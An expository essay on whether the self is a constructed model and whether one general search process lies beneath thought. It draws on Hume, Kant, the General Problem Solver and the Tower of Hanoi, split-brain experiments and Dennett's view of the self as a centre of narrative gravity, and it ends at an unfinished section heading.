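# The Self as a Constructed Model, and Whether One Reasoner Lies Beneath It

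## Felt unity, self-models and search: what the question is

A self-model is a representation that a system builds of its own body, states, history or thinking. Several theories in the philosophy of mind and cognitive science hold that the self is such a representation. Some describe it as the main character in the story a person tells about their life, and others as a model of the whole organism that the brain updates as it moves the body. On either account, feeling like one thinker in charge does not show that there is one. Buddhist philosophers defended versions of the idea in antiquity, as did European philosophers in the eighteenth century, and neurologists, psychologists and computer scientists have since joined the dispute.

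The opposite impression is very common. Someone spends the morning on a tax return, the afternoon on a quarrel between two children and the evening on a chess problem, and it seems to them that the same "I" took up each one, thought it through on its merits and decided. That impression combines three claims:

- (A) The person has one self-representation.
- (B) One search process serves all the person's tasks. A search process is a procedure that generates possible plans or solutions and selects among them by a goal.
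- (C) That process is goal-neutral: it works by the same method and equally well whatever the goal, with no pull from the thinker's other wants.

Claim A concerns what the brain represents, while B and C concern how it works. A does not imply B, because many processes can jointly produce a representation of one thing. A weather service, for example, combines readings from hundreds of stations into a map of a single storm. People are tempted to infer B from A because they know their own thinking largely through their self-model, and if that model represents one thinker, they will report one.

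B also differs slightly from the idea of a central controller, a single part or process that receives the relevant information and directs behaviour. A controller might pass each problem to a different specialist, in which case there would be one controller and many searches.

### Hume and Kant on the single "I"

Some philosophers of the early eighteenth century thought that a single self needed no argument, because everyone is conscious of it at every moment. Hume, in *Of personal identity*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), replied that he could not find it. Whenever he looked inward he found "some particular perception or other", of heat or cold, love or hatred, and never a thing that had the perceptions. On his theory, every real idea derives from some impression, so the idea of an unchanging self would need an impression that stays the same for a whole life, and no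 impression does. He concluded that people are bundles of perceptions in rapid succession. He compared the mind to a theatre, but cautioned that we have no notion of the place where the scenes appear.

Hume thought nearly everyone believes in a lasting self because following a chain of closely related objects feels almost the same as watching one unchanging object, so the imagination replaces the chain with a single object. People call a ship the same ship after repairs have changed most of it, and an oak the same oak when none of the sapling's matter remains. Resemblance and causation link the perceptions in a mind, and memory supplies the resemblance by calling up images of past perceptions. Hume called the resulting identity "only a fictitious one". He preferred to compare the mind to a republic, which can change its members, its laws and even its constitution and remain the same republic.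 Dennett's *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity* presents a modern relative of this fiction, in which the self is an abstraction like an object's centre of gravity.

Hume's failure to find a search process running beneath all his thoughts is weak evidence that it was absent, because such a process would not have appeared as one more perception among them. He also allowed that other people might perceive something simple and continued in themselves. But he does challenge the claim that we are directly acquainted with a single thinker, so anyone who believes in one needs an argument for it.

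In *The Dialectical Inferences of Pure Reason*, part of the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant criticised "rational psychology", the attempt to deduce the nature of the soul from the proposition "I think". Its defenders, according to the philosophy index PhilPapers, included Descartes, Leibniz, Christian Wolff and Moses Mendelssohn. Kant called their inferences paralogisms, meaning arguments with a fault in their form. The strongest of them concludes that a thinking subject must have no parts. If a composite thing thought, each part would hold only part of the thought and nothing would hold the whole, just as nobody has a verse if each of its words belongs to a different being.

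Kant replied that the argument assumes what it has to prove, namely that many representations can make up one thought only inside an absolutely single subject. Concepts alone cannot rule out that the unity of a thought comes from several substances acting together, just as the motion of a body is the combined motion of its parts. Experience cannot prove the claim either, since it never shows that something is necessary. The only remaining basis is the "I" that accompanies every thought. Kant granted that this representation is simple, but only because it has no definite content, so its simplicity does not show that the subject is simple.

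He treated unity over time in the same way. An elastic ball that strikes another can pass on its whole motion. If each substance in a row likewise passed its whole state to the next, together with its consciousness of that state, the last would be conscious of all the earlier states as its own, but the same person would not have been present throughout.

Kant was arguing about souls and substances, and he did not claim that several things think in each of us. But his objection applies to brain processes too, because it concerns the inference from one represented subject to one real subject. He also held that even if a thought could be divided among many subjects, the "I" could not. So anyone who believes that many processes do the thinking has to explain why they produce a representation of one thinker.

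### What a single search process would be

The classic example of one search serving many tasks is the General Problem Solver (GPS), a program that Herbert Simon, J. C. Shaw and Allen Newell created in 1957. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) describes it. GPS kept its knowledge of a problem separate from its strategy for solving problems. According to Wikipedia's *General Problem Solver*, it could in principle take on any problem expressed in a certain logical form, such as proofs in logic or geometry.

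In *Problem Solving and Learning*, Anderson (1993) sets out the vocabulary that Newell and Simon's work gave to psychology. A problem space consists of states and the operators that turn one state into another. Solving a problem means finding a sequence of operators that leads from the present state to a goal state. The solver generates paths as it goes, without a map of the whole space, so it needs a method for choosing the next operator.

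GPS used means-ends analysis. It looked for the biggest difference between the present state and the goal, and then for an operator that would remove it. If something prevented the operator from applying, removing the obstacle became a subgoal, and the cycle started again. Newell and Simon found the same pattern in ordinary life. A father wants his son at nursery school, and the difference is distance. A car changes distance, but his car needs a battery. A repair shop has batteries, and he can reach the shop by telephone.

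The Tower of Hanoi puzzle illustrates each step. Three discs, numbered 1 to 3 from smallest to largest, sit in order of size on the leftmost of three pegs. The player must move them all to the right peg, one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Each disc can be on any of the three pegs, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 states.

The biggest difference is that disc 3, the largest, is on the wrong peg. It cannot move because discs 1 and 2 are on top of it, and moving them both to the right peg would block it there. So disc 2 has to go to the middle peg, and disc 1, which is in the way, has to move to the right peg first. Disc 2 then moves to the middle, disc 1 moves on top of it, and disc 3 moves to the right. The biggest remaining difference is disc 2, which has disc 1 on top of it. Disc 1 moves to the left, disc 2 moves to the right, and disc 1 follows. Anderson quotes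 a person who reasoned the same way while thinking aloud over a larger version, saying "the 3 is in the way".

The table gives the moves in Goldwater's (2010) notation from *Models of Problem Solving*, where L23 means that discs 2 and 3 are on the left peg and empty pegs are omitted. The last column shows what the same procedure does when the goal is a tower on the middle peg.

| Move | Goal: right peg | Goal: middle peg |
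|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disc 1 to right: L23, R1 | Disc 1 to middle: L23, M1 |
| 2 | Disc 2 to middle: L3, M2, R1 | Disc 2 to right: L3, M1, R2 |
| 3 | Disc 1 to middle: L3, M12 | Disc 1 to right: L3, R12 |
| 4 | Disc 3 to right: M12, R3 | Disc 3 to middle: M3, R12 |
| 5 | Disc 1 to left: L1, M2, R3 | Disc 1 to left: L1, M3, R2 |
| 6 | Disc 2 to right: L1, R23 | Disc 2 to middle: L1, M23 |
| 7 | Disc 1 to right: R123 | Disc 1 to middle: M123 |

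The minimum is seven moves. Disc 3 can't move until the two smaller discs are on the spare peg, which takes three moves. It then moves once, and the smaller discs need three more moves to rejoin it. For *n* discs, the same reasoning gives 2ⁿ − 1.

Only the description of the goal changed between the two columns. A search is retargetable if that change alone is enough to make it work towards a different goal. A player who had memorised the first column would solve the original puzzle just as quickly, but would still build the tower on the right when asked to build it in the middle.

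### Retargetable but not neutral

A solver can accept any goal and still be biased toward some of them. Suppose ours has a fixed bias against moving disc 1 directly from the left peg to the right, and removes that move from the list before comparing the options. Building the tower on the right requires the move twice, first and last, and each time the solver must now take the disc through the middle peg instead. The shortest solution therefore rises from seven moves to nine. Building the tower in the middle never requires the move, so the shortest solution is still seven. The solver remains retargetable, since it reaches whichever of the two goals it is given, but it is no longer goal-neutral. A record of the options it compared would not reveal the bias, because the move was removed before the comparison.

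A broader bias against certain moves could make some goals unreachable. If the solver excluded every move of disc 3 onto the middle peg, it could still build the right-hand tower in seven moves, but it could not build one on the middle peg. Retargetability always holds over some range of goals, so it helps to specify that range.

People may well do something similar. A manager who can plan a budget for any department might, when the directors ask her for savings, never list closing her own department as an option. She could weigh every option on her list fairly and sincerely call the exercise impartial. So the feeling of having thought a problem through on its merits is poor evidence for C, since it can only reflect the options the person weighed.

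A search can also work better on some problems than on others without any stray wants. Anderson reports that people are very reluctant to take steps that temporarily lead away from the goal. In the first column of the table, disc 1 reaches the right-hand peg, its final place, on move 1 but has to leave it on move 3. Someone who accepts only moves that look like progress will get stuck there, and will do better at problems that need no detour.

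Whether humans have anything like one general search process is a separate question. Newell held that all higher cognition is problem solving, and that routine tasks feel different only because practice has removed most of the searching. Anderson gives means-ends analysis the largest role in explaining how people solve problems and suspects that it is innate, but he adds that it does not organise all human problem solving. Goldwater describes a study by Yuichiro Anzai and Herbert Simon of one woman's four attempts at a five-disc tower. At first she followed simple rules, such as not moving the same disc twice in a row. By the third attempt she was setting subgoals for individual discs, and by the last she was planning how to move whole pyramids of discs. Her use of several strategies does not show that she had several search processes, because a single process could have picked up better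 methods with practice, so counting strategies will not settle claim B.

### Which self is the model of?

Claim A also needs to be more precise, because "self-representation" can mean more than one thing. Gallagher, in *Philosophical conceptions of the self* (2000), distinguished two senses of self. The minimal self is the consciousness of oneself as the immediate subject of an experience, with no extension in time. The narrative self has a past and a future, and consists of the stories that a person and others tell about that person. Someone who lost most of their memories would lose much of the narrative self but could still feel that a headache was theirs. The minimal self is harder to define, and *Minimal self-consciousness and the flying man argument* acknowledges complaints from several theorists that nobody has defined it well.

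Within the minimal self, Gallagher distinguished the sense of ownership (I am the one undergoing this) from the sense of agency (I am the one causing it). The two normally occur together, but when someone pushes you from behind, you feel that you are moving without feeling that you caused the movement. Some people with schizophrenia report thoughts in their own minds that they insist another person put there. Gallagher thinks they have lost the sense of agency for those thoughts but kept the sense of ownership.

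The sense of agency is the feeling of having produced a thought or act, so it is the part of the felt self that comes closest to claim B. For movement, Gallagher traces it to a mechanism that compares the intended movement with a prediction made from the motor command, before any feedback arrives from the body. A match produces the feeling "I did that". The psychologist Chris Frith proposed a similar check for thoughts, though Gallagher leaves open whether it explains inserted thoughts. If an account like this is correct, the feeling of authorship reflects a match between two signals and could be exactly the same whether one search or five had produced the thought.

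### Four combinations

A person might have one self-model or several, and one search process or several. Each pairing predicts something different.

| Self-models | Search processes | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| One | One | A single self-account; one local injury harms planning for every kind of goal; a new way of searching, learned on one kind of problem, helps at once with unrelated kinds |
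| One | Several | A single self-account, while separate systems solve problems from different information, fail independently and do not share their results |
| Several | One | Several self-accounts, with a trick learned under one immediately available under the others, and the same typical mistakes under all |
| Several | Several | Several self-accounts, each with its own skills and mistakes, and no transfer between them |

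GPS falls outside the table. It represented discs, pegs and goals, but needed no representation of itself to solve the puzzle. So a retargetable search can exist without a self-model, at least in a machine. It is harder to say whether a unified self-model can exist without a unified search.

Evidence for a single search is easy to overrate. Anderson notes that the time people take over a move in the Tower of Hanoi depends strongly on how many subgoals they must set first. If two searches kept their subgoals in the same memory, each would slow the other down and an injury to that memory would harm both, so an experimenter could easily mistake them for one. A better test would change how people search on one task, without affecting memory, and see whether their method changed on the others.

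Cases for the lower half of the table are rarer and more contested. Dennett discusses the published histories of "Eve" and "Sybil", two women who each seemed to have several personalities. He suspects that eager therapists drew out many of Sybil's characters by asking for them, though he finds compelling evidence that in some patients two, three or four selves had begun to form before treatment. Such histories provide evidence about the number of self-accounts but hardly any about the number of searches. To learn about the searches, someone would have to teach the puzzle to one personality and then give the discs to another.

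The best-known candidates for one self-model over several searches are patients whose surgeons have cut the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. The halves can then receive different information about the same scene. Yet Dennett reports that these patients seem as unified as anyone else, except under contrived conditions.

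## Split-brain patients: one self-account, divided processing (1962 to the present)

The corpus callosum, a bundle of more than 200 million nerve fibres, joins the two hemispheres. Surgeons cut it to stop seizures from spreading across the brain in some people whose epilepsy does not respond to drugs. The first patients seemed so little changed after recovering that Roger Sperry, a brain researcher at the California Institute of Technology, began to wonder what the callosum was for. As *A little history goes a long way* recounts, he started with cats and monkeys. They too seemed ordinary after the operation, so he designed tasks to reveal its effects. In 1962 Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph Bogen published their first results in humans.

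The experiments depend on crossed nerve pathways, as *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Human Laterality* (Reuter-Lorenz and Miller, 1998) explains. Visual signals from the left of the point a person is looking at go first to the right hemisphere, and those from the right go first to the left hemisphere. Each hand also exchanges signals mainly with the opposite hemisphere. In most people the left hemisphere controls speech. An intact callosum passes information between the hemispheres, but without one, a picture flashed on the left too briefly for the eyes to move reaches mainly the right hemisphere. Experimenters can then test what the right hemisphere has registered by asking for an answer with the left hand, and what the left hemisphere has registered by asking for one in words or with the right hand.

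Patients could name an object they saw on the right or held in the right hand. When the object was on the left, they said they had noticed nothing, yet their left hand could pick it out from a set. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) describes a patient known as Joe, who saw the word "Texas" on his left, drew a cowboy hat with his left hand and could not say why. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example with two words shown at once. If "hot" flashes on the left and "dog" on the right, the patient reports only "dog", never "hot dog", while the left hand draws a fire.

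Outside the laboratory these patients behave like anyone else and say they feel the same as before, though de Haan and colleagues caution that nobody has observed their daily lives in much detail. Soon after surgery, a patient's hands can work against each other. One patient put groceries in a cart with one hand and returned them to the shelf with the other. Such episodes become rarer with time. Reuter-Lorenz and Miller attribute this partly to the fact that each hemisphere can inhibit the other's responses, which lets the more competent one take over a task.

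Gazzaniga traced the patients' unified account of themselves to a capacity of the left hemisphere he called the interpreter, which produces a running explanation of what the person does and feels. The explanation also covers behaviour that began in the right hemisphere, and it is often wrong. Bekir and colleagues saw a possible example when they asked TJ, a woman with a completely severed corpus callosum, to copy patterns with coloured cubes. With her right hand she could not even arrange four cubes into a square, and after trying for a while she said that something was wrong with her vision. She then switched to her left hand and quickly built five of six patterns correctly and the sixth as a mirror image. This makes poor vision a very unlikely cause of her difficulty, though the evidence is anecdotal because she made only two attempts with her right hand.

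If Gazzaniga is right, a single source of explanations is enough to give a person one self-account, even if many processes produce the behaviour it explains. Dennett drew on this work for his view of the self as the chief character in an autobiography.

### Do the hemispheres search separately?

The split-brain literature's clearest measurements of search come from tasks in which people look for a target on a screen. This is simpler than planning, because the screen supplies the options and the viewer only has to inspect them. According to *Guided Visual Search Is a Left-Hemisphere Process in Split-Brain Patients*, Luck and colleagues (1989, 1994) found that patients searched twice as fast as other people when the items lay evenly on both sides of the screen.

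*Interhemispheric integration in visual search* reports an experiment on four patients from this research. The target was a red square and a blue square side by side, and the distractors were copies of it rotated by 180 degrees. Each display had two, four or eight items, either all on one side or half on each. The table shows how much the response time rose with each extra item.

| Group | Items on one side | Items on both sides |
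|---|---|---|
| Patients | 49.2 ms per item | 27.8 ms per item |
| Controls | 44.7 ms per item | 39.4 ms per item |

If each hemisphere searches its own side at the one-sided rate, the patient inspects two items at once, and the time per item should halve from 49.2 milliseconds to 24.6. The patients took 27.8, which is fairly close. Going from two items to eight would add about 295 milliseconds to their search on a one-sided display and 167 on a two-sided one. All four patients searched faster on two-sided displays. For the controls, the difference between the two kinds of display was small and not statistically significant.

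These figures fit two searches running at once in the patients and one in everybody else. The phrase "twice as fast as other people" fits less well, because the patients were about 1.4 times as fast as the controls on two-sided displays and slightly slower on one-sided displays.

The hemispheres may also search by different methods. *Guided Visual Search* describes three patients who could limit their search to the relevant part of a display only when they used the left hemisphere, even where the right hemisphere searched faster.

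Other parts of attention seem to stay joined. Gazzaniga (1987), in *Perceptual and Attentional Processes Following Callosal Section in Humans*, concluded that the hemispheres share almost no perceptual information but that the attentional system remains largely integrated. De Haan and colleagues, for example, list the attentional blink among the functions that seem to involve both hemispheres together. In this brief lapse, someone who has just spotted one target misses the next. So two visual searches can run at once and still depend on a common resource, and a researcher who measured only that resource could mistake them for a single search.

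Drawing experiments give similarly mixed results. Most people find it hard to draw a circle with one hand and a square with the other, because each shape distorts the other. Franz, Eliassen and colleagues (1996), in *Dissociation of Spatial and Temporal Coupling in the Bimanual Movements of Callosotomy Patients*, tested J.W., a 40-year-old patient, against three men of about the same age. Two lines flashed on a screen for 150 milliseconds, one on each side, and each hand drew its own line back and forth for ten seconds behind a paper screen. When one line was horizontal and the other vertical, the controls' lines deviated from the ones shown. One man could hardly draw straight lines on 72% of his trials. J.W. did better with mismatched lines than with matching ones.

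In a second experiment, the men drew three-sided rectangles as fast as they could. On average, the controls took 124 milliseconds longer to start when their two hands had to draw different sizes. J.W. needed no extra time. Franz and colleagues then asked two patients, J.W. and V.P., and two controls to copy 50 pairs of different figures. Four judges rated the patients' drawings as more accurate than the controls' on 63% of the trials and less accurate on 27%.

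The patients' hands still moved in synchrony. On more than 95% of J.W.'s strokes, both hands reversed direction within ten milliseconds of each other, much as the controls' hands did. Franz and colleagues suggest that a single processor might time the final commands to both hands, that both hemispheres might receive feedback from both limbs, or that structures below the cortex might synchronise the commands. Whichever explanation is correct, synchronised movement does not show that one process planned both shapes.

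Such a task probably doesn't involve much search, though. *The Allocation of Attention to Learning of Goal-Directed Actions* points out that the hemispheres work independently particularly in tasks like copying shapes, where the stimulus closely matches the response. The drawings are therefore good evidence for two plans of movement, but weaker evidence for two general ways of solving problems.

### The pencil in the bag

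Patients also coordinate their hemispheres in ways that bypass the callosum. Dennett reports an example from Gazzaniga's research, in which a patient reaches into a closed bag with the left hand, feels an object, such as a pencil, and has to name it. The touch signals go to the right hemisphere, which can identify the pencil but cannot produce its name. The left hand then presses the point hard into its own palm. Pain signals, unlike ordinary touch signals, go to both hemispheres, so the left hemisphere also receives the information that the object is sharp.

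The patient starts guessing aloud. The right hemisphere triggers a smile or some other visible sign when a guess is close, and another sign when the guess is correct. The patient soon announces that the object is a pencil.

Researchers call this cross-cueing. The right hemisphere cannot send the answer directly, but it can produce a pain, a smile or a movement that the left hemisphere can detect. In Dennett's description, no central controller manages the exchange. An onlooker would just see someone think for a moment and then answer.

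The example also makes it harder to count searches, because the left hemisphere guesses and the right hemisphere tests the guesses, and neither could finish the job alone. The two hemispheres have different information and carry out one search together, but neither becomes the single reasoner that the person seems to be.

Joe did something similar with numbers. De Haan and colleagues describe work in which MacKay and MacKay trained him to play a guessing game with a digit flashed on his left. He guessed aloud, and his left hand pointed up for a higher number or down for a lower one until he said the right digit. A player who halves the range each time needs at most four guesses to find one digit out of ten. The game looks like two agents communicating, but de Haan and colleagues mention that Joe may have known the digit all along and had trouble saying it, in which case the guesses only helped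 him find the word.

Dennett names no patient and cites no publication for the pencil example, so it shows how cross-cueing could work but not how often patients use it. He also endorses Gazzaniga's bolder suggestion that the operation reveals a talent everyone has, because normal minds are also bundles of partly separate systems with imperfect access to one another. The patients' ingenuity does not establish this, because they have usually had years since surgery to learn new tricks, and people with an intact callosum have less need of them.

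### Divided perception, undivided consciousness?

In 2017, Yair Pinto and colleagues found that their patients could report, with either hand or in words, that something had appeared anywhere in the visual field, and where. This challenged the classical view, on which the left hand should do best with things on the left, and speech and the right hand with things on the right.

Another of their tests examined whether performance depended on where a stimulus appeared or on how the patient responded. As de Haan and colleagues describe it, the patient matched one picture to another better when the pictures appeared on the left, and matched pictures to words better when they appeared on the right. It made no difference whether the patient answered by voice or with either hand. Pinto's group concluded that the operation divides perception but leaves a single conscious agent in control of the body.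 They wrote, in a passage quoted by Discover Magazine, that surgery does not seem to produce "two independent conscious agents within one brain".

Levy, Trevarthen and Sperry had earlier found similar evidence. They showed patients pictures that joined halves of two different faces. When the patients matched each picture to a whole face, they mostly chose the one that matched the left half, whichever hand they used.

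Critics have offered other explanations of these results. Volz and Gazzaniga suggested cross-cueing, in which one hemisphere produces a movement of the eyes or face that gives the other a cue. The movement might be too slight for an experimenter to notice but still indicate where something had appeared or which of a few familiar items it was. Corballis and colleagues pointed to connections below the cortex that the surgery leaves intact. The superior colliculus in the midbrain, for instance, combines visual information from both hemispheres and sends information to both. Each hemisphere also has some influence over the upper arm on its own side, so a correct answer from the right hand might come from the right hemisphere.

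These mechanisms could operate together, and any of them could make two agents look like one, but none rules out a single agent. De Haan and eleven colleagues, including Pinto and his critic Volz, agreed that the evidence was insufficient to decide.

They agreed on many of the facts. Most patients cannot tell whether two shapes on opposite sides match, but patients can usually judge whether two tilted lines, one on each side, would meet if extended. They can also detect apparent motion between dots on opposite sides. A patient who said "nothing" when shown a picture on the left may therefore have meant that they saw it but could not identify it.

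A later study by Pinto's group, *Visual integration across fixation*, extended the argument with one patient, DDC. He did not automatically combine visual information from the two sides, though he could do so deliberately, and he was unaware that the automatic integration had failed. Pinto's group treats this as evidence that conscious processes stay unified. DDC's unawareness matters at least as much for a theory of self-models, because it means his picture of himself left out an important division in his processing.

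Bekir and colleagues replied to Pinto with results from three new patients with a completely severed callosum. In one test, an experimenter touched a finger of a blindfolded patient, who then had to indicate the place on the same hand or the matching place on the other. All three patients were much more accurate when they answered with the touched hand. TJ was right on all 26 trials with the same hand but only 4 of 30 with the other. The other two patients scored 7 of 8 and 3 of 4 with the same hand, against 3 of 8 and 0 of 3 across hands.

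A fourth patient, BT, still had about a centimetre of callosum at the back. Anatomists usually associate this part, the splenium, with vision, so Bekir and colleagues expected him to pass the visual tests and fail the touch tests. But he scored ten out of ten in the touch test both within and across hands. He named four of five objects in his left hand, and was right nine times out of ten about whether the experimenter was holding up the same number of fingers on each side.

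All four patients still had their pathways below the cortex, but only BT showed no disconnection. This is evidence that those pathways cannot replace the callosum on their own, and that a small remnant of it can preserve much of its function. But BT had about six years to recover before his first assessment, while the others had between six months and three years. One of the three with no callosum also built every cube pattern correctly with both hands. Touch is also a different test from Pinto's visual tasks, so the new results weaken a general claim of unified control more than they cast doubt on how Pinto's patients performed.

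### How many minds, and how many searches?

In 1971 the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that there may be no whole number of minds that these patients have. If only the left hemisphere had a mind, the right hemisphere's behaviour would have to be automatic, but Nagel thought it too intelligent and flexible for that. If the patient had two minds, it would be hard to explain how the patient acts as one person nearly all the time. If the patient had one mind spanning both hemispheres, its experiences would not be unified in the way a person's experiences ordinarily are. Nagel also rejected the idea that a second mind appears only during experiments, because flashing a word on one side seems far too small a change to create one.

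Nagel concluded that we think of ourselves as having one mind because our brains are normally well integrated, and that integration comes in degrees. De Haan and colleagues give one and a half first-person perspectives as an example of partial integration, and mention that two agents might share some but not all of their experiences. If Nagel is right, the ordinary sense of being exactly one subject depends on a level of integration that a brain could partly lack.

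Searches may be easier to count than minds because experimenters can compare the speed, methods and mistakes of searches without deciding who, if anyone, is conscious of them.

Split-brain patients support claim A, that the person has one self-representation, less than their ordinary manner suggests, because their self-account comes in speech, which depends mainly on the left hemisphere. De Haan and colleagues cite research finding that both hemispheres can recognise the patient's own face equally well, which could reflect a shared self-model or two similar ones. *Interhemispheric functional connectivity* mentions a patient whose hemispheres, four decades after surgery, still showed coordinated activity in a network that researchers associate with thinking about oneself. Unlike people with dissociative identity disorder, the patients do not usually present rival characters, but one spoken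 account does not prove that there is one self-model behind it.

The case against inferring claim B from that account is stronger. Some patients conduct two visual searches at once and still feel like one person. TJ's task comes closer to planning, because she had to work out how to arrange cubes to match a picture. Her left hand succeeded where her right hand failed. This would happen if separate processes were solving the problem, but also if a single planner needed the right hemisphere's spatial skills and could apply them only through the left hand.

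The controls in the visual search experiment behaved as if they had one search, so these findings do not show that people with an intact callosum have two. Alvarez, Gill and Cavanagh (2012), in *Anatomical constraints on attention*, report that earlier studies found that attention worked independently in the two halves of the visual field when people tracked moving targets, but not when they searched a display. People tracking moving objects experience them all as parts of one scene, even though each hemisphere follows only those on the opposite side. At least during tracking, then, people with healthy brains can also feel that they have a single viewpoint while separate processes are running.

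The small number of patients limits all of these findings. Six people dominate the older literature. All six lost the callosum, and three also lost a smaller connection called the anterior commissure. Corballis (2010) describes how easily one patient's results can mislead. His group found that only the right hemisphere could mentally rotate shapes in one patient, but later tests of other patients found no such ability in either hemisphere, perhaps because the right hemisphere could not follow the instructions.

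De Haan and colleagues propose a more direct test of selection. A patient would freely choose one of four options and signal the choice by imagining a particular activity, while a scanner recorded each hemisphere's activity separately. If the hemispheres regularly made different choices, that would count against a single process selecting for the whole person. If they agreed, a link below the cortex might have carried the choice from one to the other. Surgeons now rarely cut the whole callosum, so few eligible patients remain.

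## Dennett and Minsky: the self as a useful fiction (1983 to 1991)

Gazzaniga's split-brain research helped persuade Daniel Dennett, a philosopher at Tufts University, that ordinary minds are also less unified than they seem. He then had to explain what people are referring to when they talk about their selves. He gave his answer at a symposium in Houston in 1983 and later turned his remarks into *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity*. In the same years Marvin Minsky, a computer scientist at MIT, was developing the picture of the mind that he published in 1986 as *The Society of Mind*. Both men held that people construct their selves, and that the construction is useful even though no inner person corresponds to it.

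### A point with no mass

Dennett begins with the centre of gravity of an ordinary object. This point has a location but no mass, colour or other physical property, and nobody could find it by taking the object apart. Physicists still use it. A chair falls over once its centre of gravity is no longer above its base. If someone asks why a lamp doesn't tip over, "because its centre of gravity is so low" competes with answers like "because somebody nailed it to the table".

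Physics has an exact rule for finding this point. Along any line, you multiply the mass of each part by its position, add up the results and divide by the total mass. Suppose someone sticks 10 grams of chewing gum on the handle of a 1,000-gram pitcher, 15 centimetres to the right of the pitcher's centre of gravity. The centre moves to the right by 10 × 15 ÷ 1,010, or about 0.15 centimetres. Dennett uses the gum to point out that the centre can move to its new position without passing through the points in between, which a physical object could not do.

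He then imagines a machine with many moving parts, whose centre of gravity happens to follow exactly the same path as one iron atom in the crankshaft. The atom would still not be the centre of gravity. Identifying the two would be a category mistake, because it would treat an abstraction as a physical thing.

Dennett thinks a self has the same status. People are complicated, and an observer makes better sense of them by treating what each one says and does as the life of a single character. People also interpret themselves this way, which Dennett thinks is at least as hard as interpreting anyone else.

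Dennett calls both the centre of gravity and the self fictions, but he thinks that, unlike a mirage, they remain useful to people who know what they are. An engineer who learns that a centre of gravity is not a physical part still calculates with it, because the calculations predict what will fall over. When Dennett uses the word "illusion" for his own view, he means only that people overestimate the modest unity of behaviour that the parts of a mind achieve.

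### Gilbert and Rabbit

Dennett's second comparison is between the self and a character in a novel. Conan Doyle never says how many nostrils Sherlock Holmes has, but readers may assume that Holmes does not have three. The question of whether Holmes has a mole on his left shoulder blade, however, has no answer, because nothing in the stories settles it. Aristotle either had such a mole or did not, even if nobody can ever find out. Dennett considers such gaps a basic property of fictional objects.

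If selves resemble fictional characters, some questions about real people have no answer either. A woman might wonder whether, at twenty, she wanted to be a doctor or only wanted to please her parents. Even if she remembered every conversation from that year correctly, there might be no fact that settles the question.

Dennett uses a thought experiment to argue that a character does not need an author with a self. Ishmael, the narrator of *Moby-Dick*, had such an author in Melville. Dennett imagines instead a computer that writes novels. Its designers have given it plenty of information and some partly random ways of starting a story, but they have not told it what to write. It prints "Call me Gilbert", and then the rest of Gilbert's autobiography. Dennett stipulates that the machine is not conscious and has no self. Its designers have selves, but they did not design Gilbert. Readers can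 still interpret Gilbert just as they interpret Ishmael.

Next, Dennett gives the computer wheels and a television camera. The computer still produces a novel about Gilbert, but now the story matches what happens to the robot. If you hit the robot with a baseball bat, the story soon includes someone who looks like you hitting Gilbert. If somebody locks the robot in a closet, it calls "Help me!", and if you let it out, it sends you a thank-you note signed "Gilbert". Gilbert is still a character, but much of his story is true of the robot. Dennett asks readers to take the analogy with themselves seriously.

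Because Dennett stipulates that the machine has no self, the example cannot show that human autobiographers lack one. But it does undermine the principle that only a self could make up a self. The example also leaves open how the machine composes its novel. One search might build the whole plot, testing each event against a chosen ending, or fifty programs might produce rival scenes and discard most of them. Readers would find a single Gilbert in either case, so his unity is not evidence for or against claim B, that one search process does all the work.

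Most novels are complete before anyone reads them, but people are still in the middle of their lives. Dennett therefore imagines readers sending John Updike questions about Rabbit Angstrom, the former basketball star in *Rabbit, Run*, and asking for another novel about Rabbit's early days. Updike would have no hidden answers to reveal. By writing the new book, he would settle facts about Rabbit that had been left open. Dennett thinks people constantly do this for one another and for themselves. When a friend asks a doctor why she chose medicine, she may settle the question by answering it, and then live by her answer. She cannot change what is already settled, such as the exams she passed.

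Updike might also forget what he wrote earlier and put Rabbit in two places at once. There would be no true story to recover, and readers would probably resolve the contradiction by splitting Rabbit into two characters. Dennett explains apparent cases of several selves in one body the same way. What the patient says and does makes better sense as the life of two characters than of one.

The comparisons with physics and with novels have conflicting implications, however. Careful physicists will calculate the same centre of gravity for a pitcher however it is described, but careful biographers can disagree about someone's character, and accepting a new description of herself may change a person. Dennett offers no rule for how far the facts of a life determine a self, comparable to the formula for calculating a centre of gravity from masses.

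Dennett concludes that anyone who looks for the self in the brain is making a category mistake. Selves do have rough locations. If three people sit on a park bench, three selves sit there in a row. Research may narrow the location a little, but Dennett denies that anyone will point to a cell in the hippocampus and say "that's the self". In a later lecture, *The Origins of Selves* (Dennett, 1989), he compared looking for the self to a mistake he made on his first trip to London. He followed a sign reading "Subway", which in Britain means a pedestrian underpass, and searched the corridors for trains until he came up on the other side of the street.

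This argument leaves open whether the brain contains a central planner. In the example of the machine, the iron atom exists and does follow that path. A brain could likewise contain one process that plans most of what the autobiography describes. Calling that process the self would be a mistake, but the process would still exist, and only evidence about brains could reveal it.

### Asking yourself a question

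Dennett adapts an idea from the psychologist Julian Jaynes to explain why people talk to themselves when they seem to have nothing to learn from it, though he admits the explanation is speculative. In his account, early speakers got into the habit of asking for help when they were stuck, and of answering when others asked. One day somebody asked a question with nobody around, heard it, and found that an answer came. One part of his brain had the problem and another part could solve it, but the two were poorly connected inside his head, so the question had to travel through his voice and ears. Later, people learned to form the words silently, and then simply to think them. Dennett suggests that much of conscious thought is this kind of private talk.

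Dennett cites split-brain patients as evidence, such as the one who pressed a pencil into his palm, but these cases cannot show that inner speech developed for this purpose in people with intact brains.

If the account is correct, people can think about almost anything without a general problem solver. They can put most problems into words, so one channel can carry questions about taxes, chess and quarrels to the different parts of the brain that answer them. From the inside, it would seem that a single thinker had both asked and answered. The account also implies that asking yourself a question should help when some part of the mind could answer it but has not received it, and should do little when the problem is hard to put into words or no part can solve it.

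Dennett concludes that "we are not the captains of our ships". He argues that no conscious self is straightforwardly in command of the mind's resources, and that the mind's parts have to produce whatever unity they achieve as they go along.

### Termites and presidents

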